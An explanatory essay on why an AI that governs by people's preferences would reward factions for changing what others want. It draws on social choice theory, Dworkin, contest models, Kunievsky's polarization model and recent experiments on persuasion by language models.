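# Incentives to Reshape Other People's Preferences When an AI Governs by Preference

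## What it means for an AI to rule by people's preferences

An AI ruler, which some writers call a sovereign, is an artificial intelligence with the final say over a society's collective outcomes, such as how it uses its land, who receives which resources, and what conduct the law allows. None exists, but writers on AI have asked since at least 2004 how one should make decisions. A common answer is that it should find out what people want and act on their combined preferences. Such a ruler is preference-responsive, meaning its decisions change when people's preferences change. Anyone who changes what other people want then also changes what the AI does, so propaganda, indoctrination and control over children's upbringing may become ways of getting power.

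Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, collects the usual reasons for designing an AI to rule by people's preferences. The first is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, so programmers should not impose their own ethics. The second is that some programmers would rather not think about ethics and prefer to leave the question to society. The third is that a large crowd may reach better answers than a small team. Baum finds these reasons fairly unconvincing. The third needs a standard of "better" that does not come from the crowd, and the first two assume that society has one collective view for the AI to discover. Baum argues that society has many, and that which one the AI finds depends on what its designers decided beforehand.

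### What the designers must decide first

Baum sorts those decisions under standing, measurement and aggregation.

The question of standing is whose preferences count. An AI that counts only adults leaves out a large part of humanity (about a quarter of all people are under fifteen), and one that counts only the living leaves out every future generation. Designers also have to decide whether animals and AI systems count.

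Measurement is how the AI learns what each of those people wants. It could hold votes, run surveys, or infer people's wants from how they live. It could use what people want now, or it could use idealization, which replaces this with what they would want if they were better informed or more reflective. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, a superintelligent AI would do what people would want if they knew what the AI knows, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves better. It would act only to the extent that most people's idealized wishes agree, and would leave the matter alone where they diverge, as over pizza toppings in the example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*.

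Aggregation is how the AI combines individual preferences into one decision. Elections usually give each person one vote. Markets also combine preferences, but give more weight to people with more money.

An AI can't settle whose preferences to count just by asking people, because it would first need an initial group to ask. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere came about when men voted for it.

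### Five people and three policies

In social choice theory, the study of how groups reach decisions, a preference is a comparison, so someone who prefers housing to forest wants housing more than forest. *Preference Change*, by the philosophers Strohmaier and Messerli, treats a preference as a mental state that causes choices, while many economists use the word as shorthand for the choices themselves. On the economists' reading, an AI with a complete record of people's behaviour has their preferences, but if preferences are mental states, the AI has only evidence about them and can be wrong.

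A profile is the full list of everyone's preferences at one time. Christian List's *Social Choice Theory* defines an aggregation rule as a function that turns each profile into one collective decision.

Suppose an AI ruler must decide what to do with one tract of land, and only five people's preferences count. It can build housing, keep a forest or put up a shrine. The numbers show how strongly each person wants each policy, from 0 to 10.

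| | Housing | Forest | Shrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Chloe | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Dev | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Ema | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 19 | 24 | 10 |

Under majority rule, the AI compares the policies two at a time. Housing beats the forest by three to two and the shrine by four to one, so the AI builds housing. But majority rule does not always produce a winner. If a third of a group ranks x over y over z, another third y over z over x, and the rest z over x over y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, so every option loses to another.

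If the AI adds up intensities instead, the forest beats housing by 24 points to 19, because Dev cares a great deal about it and the three people who want housing do not mind it much. This rule uses information that majority rule ignores. It also requires one of Dev's points to mean the same as one of Ana's, so designers who choose it must also choose a common scale. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought such comparisons between people had no meaning. Amartya Sen, also an economist, argued that they can be justified when a planner is judging social welfare, which is close to what an AI ruler would be doing.

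The remaining rule is the random dictator. The AI draws one of the five people by lot and does what that person wants most, so housing has a three in five chance, and the forest and the shrine have one in five each. Everyone has an equal chance of deciding, but the shrine might win even though four of the five people rank it last. The risk grows when people bargain knowing that the lottery will decide if they fail to agree. In a 2023 note on Arbital's page, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with a case in which 1 percent of people sincerely want a hell for everybody else, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. For the others, a 1 percent chance of hell is then as bad as a certain heaven is good, so the 1 percent can demand almost anything in return for leaving the draw.

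### Preferences about other people's lives

The table so far counts every point equally. Suppose only 3 of Dev's 10 points for the forest come from wanting to walk there. The other 7 come from his satisfaction that Ana, Ben and Chloe will not get their houses, because he disapproves of how they live. Those 7 points express an external preference, which is a preference about how other people live or what they receive, rather than about one's own life. If the AI leaves them out, the forest drops to 17 points and housing wins with 19.

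The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981) that a government that adds up preferences should leave out preferences for some people to count more or less than others. He imagined a community whose constitution counts everyone equally, but where many people love one member, Sarah, and want her preferences to count double. If the government counts that wish too, Sarah ends up with much more than she otherwise would, much as if the constitution had openly given her double weight. His harsher example is a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. Dworkin thought that adding up preferences is attractive only because it treats people as equals, so a government that does it for that reason cannot also try to satisfy a preference for some people to count for less.

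Dworkin argued that officials who try to satisfy the Nazi's preference act against their own reason for adding up preferences, because under the theory that justifies adding them up, the Nazi is not entitled to what he wants. He thought this was true even if the government does not endorse the Nazi's view and only registers that somebody holds it and will be disappointed. The contradiction lies in the justification, so it remains even if the arithmetic counts nobody twice. Dworkin allowed that a more modest theory could count everyone's political views equally in choosing a constitution, and let that constitution determine what is just. The difference matters for an AI ruler because it might be asked either to govern by adding up preferences or to count political views in the choice of a constitution.

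The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected to an earlier version of the argument, in which Dworkin spoke of "double counting". Hart said that nobody's preferences are counted twice, and that excluding the wishes of Sarah's admirers would undercount the admirers. Dworkin replied that preferences are unlike votes. Someone who votes for Sarah's success has used up their vote, but someone who adds a wish about Sarah to the calculation keeps the full weight of every wish about their own life. He conceded that Hart would have a point if the inputs were votes, so this reply works better for a system that adds up the intensity of preferences than for majority rule.

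The whole argument has real force for someone who wants an AI ruler because it would treat people as equals, but someone who thinks that satisfied desires are good in themselves, whoever has them and whatever they are about, can resist it. In practice, Dev may also not know how his ten points divide. Dworkin's own remedy avoids some of this sorting by giving people rights, including a right not to be put at a disadvantage because others think they should have less.

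### Changed beliefs, changed wants and false reports

Ben wants housing because he hopes to live there. Then he learns that the land floods every spring, and he switches to the forest. His ranking of the policies has changed, but he still wants a dry home. If he had instead learned nothing new about the land but come to care more for old trees than for a house, that would be what Strohmaier and Messerli call a fundamental change of preference. They note that some theorists doubt such changes ever happen, since any apparent change in what someone wants may turn out to be new information about how to get it. Strohmaier and Messerli think that fundamental preferences do sometimes change.

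The distinction can be hard to apply because a single conversation can change both. It also makes no difference to many aggregation rules. A rule that takes only rankings of policies as input treats Ben the same whether he heard about the floods or fell in love with trees.

People can also change the outcome by lying about their preferences, without changing anybody's mind. If the AI adds up whatever numbers people report, Ana can replace her scores in the original table with 10 for housing and 0 for the forest. Housing then has 23 points and the forest 20, so by exaggerating, Ana gets the policy she prefers. Conversion, by contrast, changes what another person actually wants. If Dev takes Chloe walking in the forest until she prefers it to housing, the majority becomes three to two for the forest, and every ballot is honest.

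Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, classes both as manipulation, which he defines broadly as any action that changes society's combined values so that the resulting choice suits the person acting. His definition also covers killing people who disagree, because an AI that counts only living people's values would stop counting theirs. He does not think all manipulation is bad. For example, he thinks people should keep teaching ethics, even though it changes what students value.

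Social choice theorists have mostly studied how people lie about their preferences. Their central result is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. It applies to any rule that accepts every possible set of rankings, always picks exactly one winner, can pick any of at least three options depending on the rankings, and does not simply obey one fixed person. Under every such rule, someone can sometimes get a result they truly prefer by submitting a false ranking.

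List illustrates this with the Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking. Fifteen people rank four options, and z beats x by 52 points to 51. One voter, whose honest ranking is y, x, z, w, then moves x up to first place and z down to last. Now x wins by 52 to 51, which this voter prefers to a win for z.

The theorem doesn't apply to a majority vote between only two options. It also doesn't apply to random dictatorship, where one ballot drawn at random decides the outcome, so voters have no reason to lie. In practice, the theorem may also matter less than it seems to, because voters who want to gain by lying need detailed knowledge of how others will vote and, under some rules, a great deal of computation.

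The theorem compares what a person gets from a true report with what they get from a false one, taking everybody's actual preferences as given. It therefore doesn't cover conversion, such as Dev's walks with Chloe. A majority vote between two options gives nobody a reason to lie, but its result depends entirely on what people want, so people can still have a reason to change what others want. Better measurement wouldn't prevent conversion either. An AI that could read people's preferences directly would end Ana's exaggeration because it wouldn't need her report, but it would find nothing false in Chloe's case.

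### What exists in 2026

At the end of 2026, no AI has the final say over any society. Baum wrote in 2024 that even small systems built to follow the combined values of a group were few and served mainly for research. Training on human preferences, however, is done on a very large scale. In the usual method, developers show people several answers from a model, record which ones they prefer, and train the model toward the kind of answer people favoured. Someone has chosen the raters and the questions, and the training pools the raters' judgments into one standard of behaviour, whether or not anyone thought of that as an aggregation rule. Kevin Baum (a different Baum) and Slavkovik observe in their 2025 paper, *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, that methods for aligning AI with human values tend to rely on social aggregation, often implicitly.

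A few experiments have gathered public opinion on the rules themselves. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a set of prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. The people and the model agreed about 80 percent of the time, and they disagreed most often on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested, deferred others, and set some aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI mentions pilot studies of similar size and concedes that they did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

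OpenAI's internal review decides which changes go into the Model Spec, so this process is far from rule by preferences. It still responds to preferences in a weak sense. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the rules as an evolving document that has changed as the company learned more about what users prefer. Participants in the 2025 study judged each difference in behaviour in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and OpenAI acknowledges that the study's methods do not yet capture how principles shift over time.

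## Why winning converts wins outcomes

Dev took Chloe walking until she preferred the forest to housing, which changed the majority, so the AI ruler kept the forest. Dev had given the forest 10 points and housing 1, so by his own scores the walks gained him 9 points. They were worthwhile for him if he valued the time and trouble they took at less than 9 points. The conversion incentive is what a persuader gains, judged by his or her present preferences, from the change in outcome that a conversion causes, minus what the persuader gives up to bring it about. If success is uncertain, the gain shrinks in proportion, so a one in ten chance of converting Chloe would be worth 0.9 points to Dev.

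The argument that an AI ruler would create such incentives needs four premises:

- The ruler's decisions respond to people's preferences.
- People care about outcomes that other people's preferences help to decide.
- People can change what others want.
- For somebody, doing so costs less than it gains.

Dev doesn't have to be selfish to have this incentive. He may want the forest for the sake of the owls or for Chloe's own good, and he still gains by his own standards when she comes to agree with him.

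The first premise is true by definition of any preference-responsive ruler. The second would fail if each person had a separate share of resources and cared only about that share. The third is true, but the effects have usually been small. According to *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on how AI might change people's opinions, about 5 percent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. The propaganda studies it cites found effects of around one or two points of vote share, mostly from light exposure such as a few minutes of television a week, though two points can decide a close contest. The fourth premise depends on the cost of persuasion, and *Polarization by Design* (2025), an economic model of elites who need majorities, predicts that AI will lower it.

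### Which rules give nobody a reason to convert

A rule is conversion-proof if nobody gains from converting someone else, even when converting them takes no effort or money. We can work out exactly which rules meet this definition.

Suppose Chloe's preferences change, everyone else's stay the same, and the outcome moves from x to y. If any other person, such as Dev, prefers y to x, he gains by causing the change. If he prefers x to y, he would gain by causing the reverse change in a society where Chloe started with the new preferences. So a rule is conversion-proof only if everyone else is indifferent to every change of outcome that one person's preferences can cause. This condition is also sufficient, because nobody gains by causing a change to which they are indifferent. The same holds for converting several people, since Dev would be indifferent to each step and therefore to the whole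 series.

Suppose that a society has two or more people with strict preferences over collective outcomes, meaning that nobody is indifferent between any two of them, and that any combination of strict preferences can occur. Under a conversion-proof rule, changing one person's preferences then cannot change the outcome. Since changing people one at a time can turn any profile of preferences into any other, the outcome must be the same for every profile. The only conversion-proof rule is therefore a constant one, such as always building housing regardless of what people want.

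An AI that followed a constant rule would not be governing by preferences. It would fail even the very weak requirement of unanimity, that if everyone has the same preferences, the AI does what they all like best. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats unanimity as one of two basic requirements for combining preferences in AI training, along with strategyproofness, which means that nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. Random dictatorship meets both, and the paper finds that one idealized form of training on human feedback amounts to it. But any rule that meets unanimity must choose A when everyone wants A and B when everyone wants B, so it is not constant. With strict preferences, someone can therefore gain by changing someone else's preferences.

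If one fixed person decides, that person has no reason to lie about their preferences, but everyone else still has a reason to change those preferences, and only one person to influence. Bernheim and Whinston (1986) modelled a closely related situation, in which parties with conflicting interests offer rewards or bribes to a single decision-maker.

The nearest published theorem also concerns bribes. In *Manipulation through Bribes*, Schummer (2000) studied rules that choose an outcome and assign each person a sum of money. He looked for rules under which no one can pay another person to misreport and leave both better off. He proved that if the number of outcomes is finite and people's valuations can shift gradually from any one to any other, then under such a rule no one's report affects anyone else's payoff. If the possible valuations are also varied enough, the rule must be constant. Mizukami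 (2003) reached the same conclusion from weaker conditions in *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions*.

Unlike conversion, a bribe has to compensate the person who takes it. Suppose three people share a hall. They want it at 18, 20 and 25 degrees, and each loses one dollar's worth of comfort for every degree away from their ideal. The AI picks the middle value, 20. The person who wants 25 would gain two dollars from a move to 22, but the person who wants 20 would lose two dollars and so would demand at least that much to lie. The briber would therefore gain nothing, and Schummer uses preferences of this shape as an example where the middle-value rule is bribe-proof. If the person who wants 25 instead gets the one in the middle to sincerely want 22, the AI sets the hall to 22 and nobody needs compensating. Conversion also requires less trust, because a convert only has to report their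 preference honestly, while Schummer's theorem assumes that the briber will pay and the other person will lie as agreed.

Some rules pass both tests when people can be indifferent. In another of Schummer's examples, two people in neighbouring offices each have an air conditioner, and one of the machines is noisy. Its owner may run it by paying the neighbour one unit of money, which exactly compensates for the noise, so the neighbour has no reason to change what the owner wants. The owner cannot hear the neighbour's machine and doesn't care whether it is on. But this works only because the compensation needed for the noise is always one unit. If the noise bothered the neighbour less, the neighbour would profit from the same payment and have a reason to persuade the owner that the office was too hot.

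A different impossibility result covers influence on what people express. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (Adachi, Chau and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each person's public vote reflects a weighted average of their own wishes and other people's. It proves that, unless everybody already agrees on the best option, no rule that adds up people's utilities with positive weights gives the same result under every possible pattern of influence. In its two-person illustration, a follower gives 60 percent of the weight to the other person's wishes, and the group's best option moves from 0.82 to 0.38 on the scale of choices. The paper proposes holding some votes in private and comparing them with the public ones to learn who sways whom. This method assumes that private votes are free of influence, so it would not detect Dev's influence on Chloe, who would give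 the same answer in private.

### What a convert is worth

The result above establishes only that somebody can gain in some situation. How much they gain depends on the rule.

Suppose 100 people must choose between A and B, and 48 want A while 52 want B. Let V be the value to A's side of getting A rather than B, and suppose that under majority rule a tie leaves B in place. Two converts produce a tie, which gains A's side nothing. A third makes the vote 51 to 49, and A wins. Together the three converts are worth V, or an average of a third of V each. A fourth is worth something only because A's side might later lose a supporter.

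Under proportional division, the AI might split 100 equal plots of land between the two uses, and each convert would shift one plot. Under random dictatorship, each convert shifts the probability by one percentage point. If A's side values every plot equally and does not mind risk, a convert is worth one hundredth of V under both rules, whatever the current split.

Whether majority rule is worse than the two proportional rules depends on the resources needed to convert each person. If each convert takes resources worth 2 percent of V, nobody would want one under the proportional rules, but under majority rule A's side would spend 6 percent of V to gain three and win everything. If each takes only half a percent, A's side has a reason to convert all 52 opponents under the proportional rules, but a reason to stop soon after the third under majority rule. Majority rule can also reward conversion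 in a lopsided society. With 30 people for A and 70 for B, A's side needs 21 converts, each worth nearly 5 percent of V if it has the resources to convert them all.

In a world of eight billion people, one convert under the proportional rules would be worth one eight-billionth of V, which for most people would be too little to justify a conversation. Only people who can convert many others at once, such as the leaders of parties, churches, broadcasters and governments, would have a serious incentive.

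### When both sides persuade

B's supporters will respond. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of economic models in which rivals spend resources to win a prize, opens with two parties that advertise to win office. If they spend G₁ and G₂, the first party wins with probability G₁/(G₁ + G₂), its share of the total spending. Its expected gain is that probability times V, the value of winning, minus G₁.

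One more unit of spending raises the first party's chance of winning by G₂/(G₁ + G₂)², so it should keep spending until V × G₂/(G₁ + G₂)² equals 1, the cost of the extra unit. If the parties are equal, both spend the same amount G, and the condition becomes V/(4G) = 1, so each spends a quarter of V. Together they spend half the value of the prize, and each has the same even chance of winning as in a coin toss, which would require no spending.

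A party's share of total spending can also represent the share of the prize it receives. The same waste can therefore arise when the prize is divided proportionally, even though no single convert then decides the whole outcome. The waste grows with the number of rivals. Three equal rivals together spend two thirds of the prize's value, and ten spend nine tenths.

A small early lead barely reduces what rivals spend. In Corchón's version, each side starts with some chance of winning. If two rivals have equal costs and both value the prize at V, each spends V times the product of their starting chances. Starting from 48 and 52 percent, each spends just under 25 percent of V, and their final chances are still 48 and 52 percent. Starting from 10 and 90 percent, each spends only 9 percent. In this model, rivals spend most on persuasion where opinion is evenly split, and their spending rises in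 proportion to the value of the prize.

How much the two sides spend depends on how strongly spending affects the result. If each side's chance of winning were proportional to the square root of its spending, two equal rivals would each spend an eighth of V, and if spending made no difference, they would spend nothing. The model also treats all spending as waste, which undervalues campaigns that teach people something true. Corchón distinguishes pure fights over a prize from contests that produce something useful, such as research competitions, and a campaign that tells voters about spring floods is partly of the second kind. A side can still do better by fighting than by tossing a coin if it values the prize more than about 2.4 times as much as its rival does.

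People on each side are also tempted to let others do the work. Ema gained two points when the forest beat housing, though she never went on a walk. Corchón presents a result in which the larger group still makes more effort in total, although each of its members makes less, if everyone values the prize equally and finds each additional bit of effort harder than the last. This contrasts with economists' argument that the temptation to rely on others should cripple large groups. In Corchón's model, the 52 would make slightly more effort in total than the 48. A smaller group can make more effort than a larger one if the winners have to divide the prize, because each member then has more to gain.

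### Stronger feelings and harder minds

If the AI adds up intensities, a faction can win without converting any opponents. Suppose each of the 48 prefers A by 5 points and each of the 52 prefers B by 5 points. B leads by 260 to 240. If A's leaders raise their supporters' margin to 5.5 points, A has 264 and wins. This may well be easier than winning over opponents, because supporters are already listening. Adding up intensities would therefore reward leaders for describing every defeat as a catastrophe. Making the other side care less would work equally well, since 52 people at 4.5 points each total 234, less than A's original 240.

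Majority rule avoids this as long as everybody votes. An AI that adds up how strongly people feel could limit the problem by giving each person the same number of points to spread over all issues, but a leader would then gain by making followers lose interest in everything except A.

People can also change themselves. An AI that read Ana's mind would detect her exaggerated scores, but suppose she could make them true by choosing company and reading that left her caring only about houses. The AI would then find a 10 for housing and a 0 for the forest and build the houses, giving her a gain of 2 points by her original scores. Perfect measurement would therefore make lying pointless, but people who would benefit from a false report could still get the same outcome if they could change themselves enough to make it true. They would have to live with their new preferences, which may deter many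 of them.

Other people will make their own minds harder to change in self-defence. *Risks from AI persuasion* predicts that if AI becomes highly persuasive, people will restrict themselves and their children to material that fits their ideology, for fear that someone else's AI will manipulate them. At the extreme, society could break into isolated groups that cooperate poorly. A preference-responsive ruler would add another motive, because everyone on a side loses when one of its members wavers. Since ties leave B in place, B's side is safe if it keeps 50 of its 52 supporters, so it would benefit from making 50 of them impossible to persuade, but then information about the floods couldn't persuade them either.

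### Removing opponents and other ways to change the count

Conversion is only one way to change the result when an AI ruler combines people's preferences. Baum sorts these ways by whether they affect standing, measurement or aggregation, and by whether they happen while designers are building the system or once it is running.

| | While designers build the system | Once the system is running |
|---|---|---|
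| Standing | Count only allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Force rivals to assimilate |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | No separate entry, as Baum treats hacking the count as a change of design |

Once the system is running, people can change what it measures by converting others. Baum's examples include ethics teaching and open argument as well as propaganda and "re-education". Manipulation of the design can be hard to spot because there are several defensible ways to decide whose values count and how. Designers could work out which one gives the result they want, then defend it on principle. Outsiders could hack the system or deceive the people who build it.

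A side that is behind has to remove more opponents than it would have to convert. If 48 people support A and 52 support B, A's side would have to remove five B supporters to lead 48 to 47, while converting three would put it ahead 51 to 49, because each convert takes one from B and adds one to A. But removal needs nobody's agreement, and opponents cannot win a dead person back. Baum points out that if the AI counts everyone now alive, and only them, killing opponents breaks no rule about whose values count. The objection has to come from the law, or from an ethics that does not depend on adding up people's values. An AI that counts only today's population also gives Indigenous peoples' values less weight because of past genocide, without which they would make up a much larger part of the population of the Americas.

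In Baum's most extreme case, one country invests in AI and another in weapons. The first completes an AI designed to follow the values of everyone alive in both countries. The second then kills everyone in the first, so the AI follows the values of those who remain. Baum thinks states would usually be unwilling to kill on that scale to bias an AI, but might make an exception for a superintelligent one. He also worries that an attacker could miscalculate, since governments considered nuclear war for decades before anyone discovered nuclear winter. The case requires an AI that is worth a war but fails to prevent one, which is most plausible just before the AI takes control.

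Members of the Ku Klux Klan used violence to keep Black Americans from voting. Campaigners can use less violent methods, such as telling a rival's supporters the wrong polling day or running advertisements that discourage them from turning out. Governments have also tried to influence who is born, through fertility policy and forced sterilization. If AI systems' preferences also counted, someone could make copies of an AI that shared their own values.

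### What differs from an ordinary democracy

Elections also respond to preferences, so somebody can gain by converting voters, and parties spend heavily on it. Many people consider this one of democracy's strengths. Baum agrees when the converting is done by open argument, because people's moral views start out unfinished and are refined by hearing others defend theirs. A constant rule would protect everyone from propaganda, but only by ignoring good arguments too. If Ben learns that the land floods every spring, the AI should respond. Any rule that lets it respond rewards whoever told him, and would equally reward someone who had invented the floods.

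This is a good objection to rejecting an AI ruler solely because of the conversion incentive. But it doesn't address the strength of that incentive, which could be much greater under an AI ruler than under elections.

One reason is that an AI with the final say over collective outcomes may face none of the limits that courts, a constitution, other levels of government and other countries place on the winner of an election. Winning would then be worth more, so V would be larger, and in Corchón's model spending rises in proportion to V. Baum likewise expects people to manipulate more capable systems more aggressively. Democracies offer only partial reassurance, since people have suppressed votes and rigged elections for much smaller prizes.

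The AI might also consult people's preferences constantly. Elections come every few years, and a voter who switches sides and then switches back between them has no effect on the result. With constant updating, every conversion affects outcomes immediately. Each victory is also worth less, because the other side can reverse it the next week. But equal rivals would then each spend a quarter of the year's prize every year. *Polarization by Design* adds that people's preferences tend to persist, so whoever shapes opinion today can also win later contests more easily.

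The permanence of a win could matter most. Let v be the value of having A rather than B for one year. A four-year term is worth 4v, and two equal rivals would each spend v trying to win it. Suppose instead that the winner keeps control until something reverses the result, with a 1 percent chance of that each year. The win then lasts 100 years on average and, without discounting the future, is worth 100v. Each rival would spend 25v, more than the full value of six four-year terms.

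An AI that ruled permanently could still reverse its decisions when enough people changed their minds, as long as it kept listening to the losers. But the winners may not want it to. *Risks from AI persuasion* starts from the observation that people generally want to lock in their ideologies and impose them on others. Elected leaders who try this need years of cooperation from officials, soldiers and judges, and they often fail to get it. An AI ruler that simply did what the majority wanted could stop counting the minority as soon as the majority asked. If 48 people supported A and 52 supported B, the third person to switch from B to A would give A a majority and, if the AI then stopped counting the minority, would decide every later vote as well.

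## How cheaper persuasion changes what rival factions do

In Corchón's contests, each side spends once and then learns who won. Real factions try to persuade the same public repeatedly, so each has to consider where its efforts will leave opinion for the next round. Nadav Kunievsky of the University of Chicago models this in *Polarization by Design* and asks what happens as AI makes persuasion cheaper.

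### One faction whose aims may change

In each period of the model, society adopts one of two policies by majority rule. An elite, meaning any group that can move public opinion, wants policy 1 in some periods and policy 0 in others because circumstances change. It learns at the start of each period which policy it wants, but it can't know which it will want next. It wins a prize whenever society adopts the policy it currently wants. An even split of opinion is enough, because the elite breaks ties.

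Each extra point of public opinion costs more to move than the last, which economists call a convex cost. The idea is that a few people are easier to win over than a whole society. In his simulations, Kunievsky sets the cost at k times the square of the shift, where the shift is a fraction of the public, so a smaller k means cheaper persuasion. The prize here is worth 1.

In the last period, the elite has no later periods to consider. If the majority already supports what the elite wants, the elite does nothing. Otherwise it moves support to 50 percent and no further, provided this costs no more than the prize is worth. With a prize of 1 and a cost of k × shift², the largest shift worth making is √(1/k). This is 10 percentage points at k = 100 and 50 points at k = 4. A 50-point shift would overcome even unanimous opposition, though the elite would only break even.

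With another period still to come, the elite may do best by reducing public support for the policy it currently wants. Suppose k = 100, the elite wants policy 1, and 56 percent of the public already supports it. There is an even chance that the elite will want policy 0 next time, when it would have to move opinion 6 points at a cost of 0.36, so its expected cost is 0.18. If it instead reduces support for policy 1 to 54 percent now, that costs 0.04 today and lowers the expected later cost to 0.08, for a total of 0.12.

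Kunievsky proves that a single elite always either leaves opinion alone or moves it toward an even split. Moving it away from an even split would cost something without any immediate gain, since a bare majority already wins, and would make a later reversal more expensive. If the game goes on forever, opinion that reaches an even split stays there. Cheaper persuasion speeds up this movement. In the two-period example, an elite with 70 percent support does nothing when the persuasion cost parameter k is 100, because moving opinion close enough to 50 percent to make a later reversal feasible would cost more than it could gain. When k is 4, the elite moves opinion to about 63 percent.

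None of this requires the elite to be selfish. A government that only wanted the best policy for everybody, and expected the best policy to change, would have the same reason to keep the public divided. The model leaves out the harms of division, such as political violence, and those harms might stop a well-meaning government from acting this way.

### Two factions that take turns

In this version, the first elite, A, has a rival, B, that always wants the opposite policy. A can move opinion in the first period and B in the second. The starting values are again k = 100 and 56 percent support for policy 1, which A currently wants.

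B gains by overturning any majority less than 10 points from an even split. If A leaves opinion at 56 percent, B is certain to get its way next period. If A raises support to 60 percent, overturning the majority would use up the whole prize, so B leaves opinion where it is. The extra 4 points cost A 0.16. In return, A has an even chance of still wanting policy 1 next period and getting it, which is worth 0.5. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock". It isn't a full lock because A's aims may change, and the majority A built would then serve B. Without a rival, A would have cut its majority to 54 percent.

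Cheaper persuasion makes a majority cheaper to build but also easier to overturn, so A has to build a larger one. If A starts with a lead of g over 50 percent, the nearest safe majority costs it (1 − g√k)², which rises as persuasion gets cheaper (as k falls). With a lead of 6 points, A builds a majority of 60 percent at k = 100, at a cost of 0.16, and one of 70 percent at k = 25. Below about k = 24, A stops building a safe majority, because it would cost more than the 0.5 it is worth. At k = 4, only a unanimous public would be safe, and reaching it would cost 0.77.

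Kunievsky's simulations of a rivalry over 600 periods show a similar turning point. When persuasion is expensive, neither elite tries to shift opinion across wide ranges of it, so a lopsided society stays lopsided. When persuasion is very cheap, both elites pull opinion back toward an even split, however large the majority.

### What carries over to an AI ruler

The 50 percent threshold also applies to an AI that follows majority rule, but not to one that uses proportional division or random dictatorship, where factions have no threshold to stay close to or guard.

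Only factions whose aims may change have this motive to keep society divided. A government or a large company may be such a faction, but Dev wants the forest this year and will still want it next year. A faction with fixed aims has a stronger motive to build a safe majority than A had in the example, because it knows it will want the same policy later. It would gain 1 instead of 0.5 for the same cost of 0.16.

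The model's assumption that factions take turns fits worst, because under an AI ruler nobody needs to hold office to persuade people. Factions would campaign at the same time, as they do in Corchón's contests. The model would fit better if one faction had sole use of a superior persuasion system for a few months and knew its rivals would soon catch up.

The prize for winning would also differ under an AI ruler. In the model, winning lasts one period and is worth 1. If it is worth V instead, the largest shift in opinion worth making is √(V/k). At k = 100, a decision worth 25 periods would justify moving opinion by 50 points, the same shift that a one-period prize would justify at k = 4. An AI ruler whose decisions lasted could therefore cause as much persuasion as a steep fall in the cost of persuasion.

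Finally, the model assumes that opinion stays where the last elite left it, and that anyone who spends enough can move it. Experiments can test both assumptions.

### How far a conversation moves adults

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from adults in the United Kingdom for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues. Compared with a control group, agreement moved by 9.4 points in the average version of the experiment. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start.

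The models were more persuasive when told to provide information than when told to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. In the most persuasive versions, about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several draft replies. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A faction could therefore get much of the benefit without needing access to the largest systems or facing their developers' safeguards.

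Views of candidates moved less than views of policies, at least in the United States. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in the 2024 election. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, people who talked with a chatbot for the candidate they opposed warmed to that candidate by roughly two to four points out of 100, and few changed how they planned to vote. In Canada and Poland, where 1,530 and 2,118 people took part before the 2025 elections, the shift was about ten points. David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that the American effect was substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign ads, though not huge.

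Researchers disagree about how much conversation adds to persuasion. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found effects of 2.5 to 4 points and could not show that an interactive chat was more persuasive than a single generic message. In a much larger study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message.

AI is also more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with ordinary internet users, winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 text conversations. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved people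 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. Among people who began on the opposing side, 48 percent of those who talked with AI ended up in agreement, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. When the researchers held it to the debaters' writing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and listeners could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. If that holds more widely, a faction that invents spring floods on the land would persuade Ben about as well as a faction that has found evidence of real floods.

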